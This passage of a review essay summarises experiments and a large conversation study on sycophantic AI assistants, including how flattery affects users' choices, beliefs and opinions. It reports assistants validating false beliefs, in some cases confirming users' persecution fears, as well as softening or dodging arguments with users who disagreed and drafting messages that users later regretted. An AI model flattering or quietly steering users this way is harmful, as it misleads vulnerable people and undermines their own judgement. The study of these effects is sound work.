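ordinary assistant: −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

more sycophantic assistant: −0.012 − 0.021 = −0.033

Without AI, the gap between the choices of people leaning high and those of people leaning low was 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary assistant lowered the choices of the first group and raised those of the second, which narrowed the gap by about a fifth. With the more sycophantic assistant, the gap was about the same as without AI. Given the standard error of 0.036, it is unlikely to have widened by more than about 0.04.

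Because the instruction was randomly assigned, the difference between the two assistants is good evidence that extra sycophancy reduces convergence. The gap also narrowed less on tasks with a higher share of supporting arguments, by about 0.11 standard deviations for every ten percentage points. This is only a correlation, because the tasks also differed in other ways.

A simplified version of the model in the paper's appendix shows how an assistant can lean towards what each user wants and still bring their choices closer together. Suppose Ruth and her colleague Daniel each have £1,000 to divide between shares and savings. Ruth is inclined to put £700 into shares and Daniel £300. The assistant estimates that £500 is best for both, but it shifts its advice £100 towards what each user wants, so it suggests £600 to Ruth and £400 to Daniel.

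If they expect this slant, they can correct for it. Each works out that the unslanted advice was £500. Suppose they give the corrected advice a weight of one quarter and their own view three quarters:

Ruth: ¾ × £700 + ¼ × £500 = £650

Daniel: ¾ × £300 + ¼ × £500 = £350

The gap between them falls from £400 to £300. Other combinations of actual and expected slant give different results:

| Actual slant | Slant they expect | Advice to Ruth | Advice to Daniel | Ruth's choice | Daniel's choice | Gap |
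|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | – | – | £700 | £300 | £400 |
| £100 | £100 | £600 | £400 | £650 | £350 | £300 |
| £100 | £0 | £600 | £400 | £675 | £325 | £350 |
| £300 | £100 | £800 | £200 | £700 | £300 | £400 |
| £300 | £0 | £800 | £200 | £725 | £275 | £450 |

Even if they take the advice at face value, a slant of £100 brings them closer, because £600 is still less than Ruth had planned to invest and £400 is more than Daniel had. A slant of £300 leaves the gap unchanged if they expect £100, much as the more sycophantic assistant did in the experiment. It drives them apart only if they expect a slant of less than £100. The general rule, where w is the weight they give to the advice, is:

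change in gap = w × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap]

Several results fit this explanation. On the seven tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary assistant reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations, so it gave them useful information. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, perhaps because they had learned to expect flattery. But Conlon and Schwardmann did not measure what slant people expected, and frequent users may differ from others in many ways.

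There was little support for other explanations. People who chatted for longer did not converge more, which counts against the idea that extra thinking time was responsible. Opposing arguments did not seem to influence people more than supporting ones. Sycophancy also did not appear to make criticism easier to accept, since opposing arguments were no more closely linked to convergence when they came with supporting ones.

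Most experts expected a different result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. About 85 per cent correctly predicted that the ordinary assistant would be sycophantic. But 82.3 per cent expected a sycophantic assistant to push choices further apart, and only 10.0 per cent predicted convergence at least as large as the actual effect. Almost three-quarters of those who predicted convergence seem to have done so for the wrong reason, since their answers implied that flattery would backfire and make users reconsider. The survey asked about sycophancy first, which may have encouraged experts to expect divergence.

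Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that present AI advice tends to improve judgement. The accuracy results support this for tasks with correct answers, but convergence is harder to call an improvement in the other 23 tasks. If Ruth likes risk and Daniel doesn't, they have good reason to invest different amounts, and an assistant that draws both towards £500 may be overriding their preferences. People became more confident in these choices, but that doesn't show the choices suited them.

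The gap between two groups' averages can shrink while some people in each group become more extreme. In the example, the same advice can widen or narrow the gap depending on how much slant people expect, so someone who trusts the assistant completely could become more extreme even if most users do not.

### Why the two experiments reached different conclusions

Cheng and colleagues found that a sycophantic model made people surer of themselves than a critical one did. Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary, fairly sycophantic assistant moved people away from their first inclination, compared with using no AI. These results are compatible because the comparisons differ. When Conlon and Schwardmann compared two assistants, the more sycophantic one also left people closer to their original view.

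The effect may also depend on the subject. A person deciding how to divide a small sum of money has little pride at stake, and the assistant has the same facts as the user. In a quarrel, the assistant hears only one side, and someone who has behaved badly may very much want to hear that they were right. Tasks involving moral or social choices converged about as much as the others, but those choices concerned strangers rather than friends or partners. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could have stronger effects on matters closer to a person's identity. They cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues (2025) in which standard models did not change attitudes to four divisive political issues, while deliberately sycophantic or critical ones sometimes did.

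The findings on what people want also seem to conflict. Most participants in the choice experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues picked the sycophantic assistant. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, people rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though the second difference could be due to chance (p < 0.10). Perhaps people enjoy agreement up to a point. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral assistant had no validating language, while Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary assistant already agreed with people a good deal.

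That could limit how sycophantic companies want their products to be. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6. All of them gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but none was as one-sided as the deliberately sycophantic assistant, and the average had not risen significantly since 2024. The test covered first replies to messages about economic decisions from users with no stored profile. Models might agree more when they have a profile, as several did in Jain and colleagues' tests.

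### An agreeable manner with opposing content

An assistant can flatter someone while arguing against them. In the voice experiment by Frantzi and colleagues, 616 people in the UK rated whether feminism had gone too far, from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). Most then talked to GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group instead recorded their own views. The researchers assigned the model one of the two positions or none, but never told it to persuade anyone.

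Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the model was assigned that position, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it was assigned that one. When the model had no assigned position, people moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough". When it argued for "not far enough", the people who had disagreed most at the start moved furthest.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified each conversation as sycophantic or not. The definition included disagreement so soft or indirect that it left the user's view effectively unchallenged. By this standard, 98 per cent of conversations were sycophantic when the assistant was assigned no position, and 87 per cent when it was assigned either position.

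Sycophancy was associated with feeling better about the conversation, feeling more aligned with the model and finding it more persuasive, but not with a change of opinion (b = −0.05, standard error 0.25). Frantzi and colleagues also found no significant sign that the link between sycophancy and opinion change depended on people's original opinions, as it would if flattery pushed supporters and critics of feminism in opposite directions and the two effects cancelled out.

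This is weak evidence that sycophancy has no effect on opinions. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic, leaving few to compare with the rest. The researchers also did not assign sycophancy at random, so conversations without it may have differed in other ways. For instance, the model might have been less agreeable mainly with people who argued back.

There is stronger evidence that people misjudge how much a model has influenced them. Participants found the model about equally persuasive whichever position it argued for, though one position moved opinions two and a half times as far as the other. When the model argued that feminism had gone too far, it addressed the reasons of 92 per cent of the people who agreed with it but 25 per cent of those who disagreed. With those who disagreed, it often changed the subject or softened its claims instead. Eder and colleagues found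 a similar mismatch between how persuasive a model seemed and how far it moved people.

For someone like Ruth, a pleasant conversation is therefore not a reliable sign that the assistant supported her view. The assistant might praise her dedication throughout and still move her towards staying in nursing, and she might remember only that they agreed.

### Signs of weakened judgement in real conversations

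Experiments rarely include people in crisis or people who have come to treat an assistant as an authority. To look for such cases, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and university researchers, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Software removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. To protect users' privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations rather than the conversations themselves.

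The ratings covered three risks: that a user would form false beliefs, that they would leave moral judgements to the assistant, and that they would hand over decisions or actions that ought to express their own values. Sharma and colleagues call these risks "disempowerment potential" because it is seldom possible to tell from a single conversation what a person values or does afterwards. A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe risks of the other two kinds were rarer.

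Personal subjects carried more risk. At least one of the three risks was moderate or severe in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Among conversations with a moderate or severe risk of false beliefs, sycophantic validation was the most common cause, and outright invention was rare. Users typically asked for confirmation, received it and built on it, and in most of these conversations the risk grew over time. In some, Claude used words such as "CONFIRMED" to support users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them.

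Some users also depended on the assistant for ordinary decisions. One summary describes people asking whether to shower or eat first, dismissing other sources of help and worrying about message limits. Disempowerment potential was also more common in conversations with stronger signs of reliance. Reliance might make people easier to mislead, or people who are already struggling may both rely on the assistant more and ask it for riskier kinds of help.

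In their main findings, Sharma and colleagues observed Claude validating false beliefs, but they had no comparison group to show what those users would have believed otherwise. Someone convinced that their family was spying on them might have found confirmation elsewhere or let the idea go. The researchers also analysed one conversation at a time and could not follow a person over several weeks, so they could not tell whether a stored memory of earlier suspicions made Claude more likely to confirm new ones.

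The rates are also uncertain. In a check against human ratings, more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level on the four-level scale. A "severe" rating would meet that standard even if a person had rated the conversation moderate. Because these events are so rare, a few such errors in every thousand conversations would change the rates considerably.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate or severe risk was more common at the end of 2025 than a year earlier. The rise was clearest after May 2025, around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. It could reflect the new models, a change in who was giving feedback, or users' growing willingness to confide in AI. Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe risk a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Training on such ratings could therefore reward the assistant's behaviour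 in those conversations, as OpenAI's thumbs-up signal may have done with GPT-4o.

In a small number of conversations, users said they had acted on what Claude told them. Some had sent partners or relatives messages it had drafted and regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, compared with 0.018 per cent for actions at odds with the user's values. Some of the users with false beliefs had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most still held the belief and expressed no regret, so a company that relied on complaints to find such cases would miss them.
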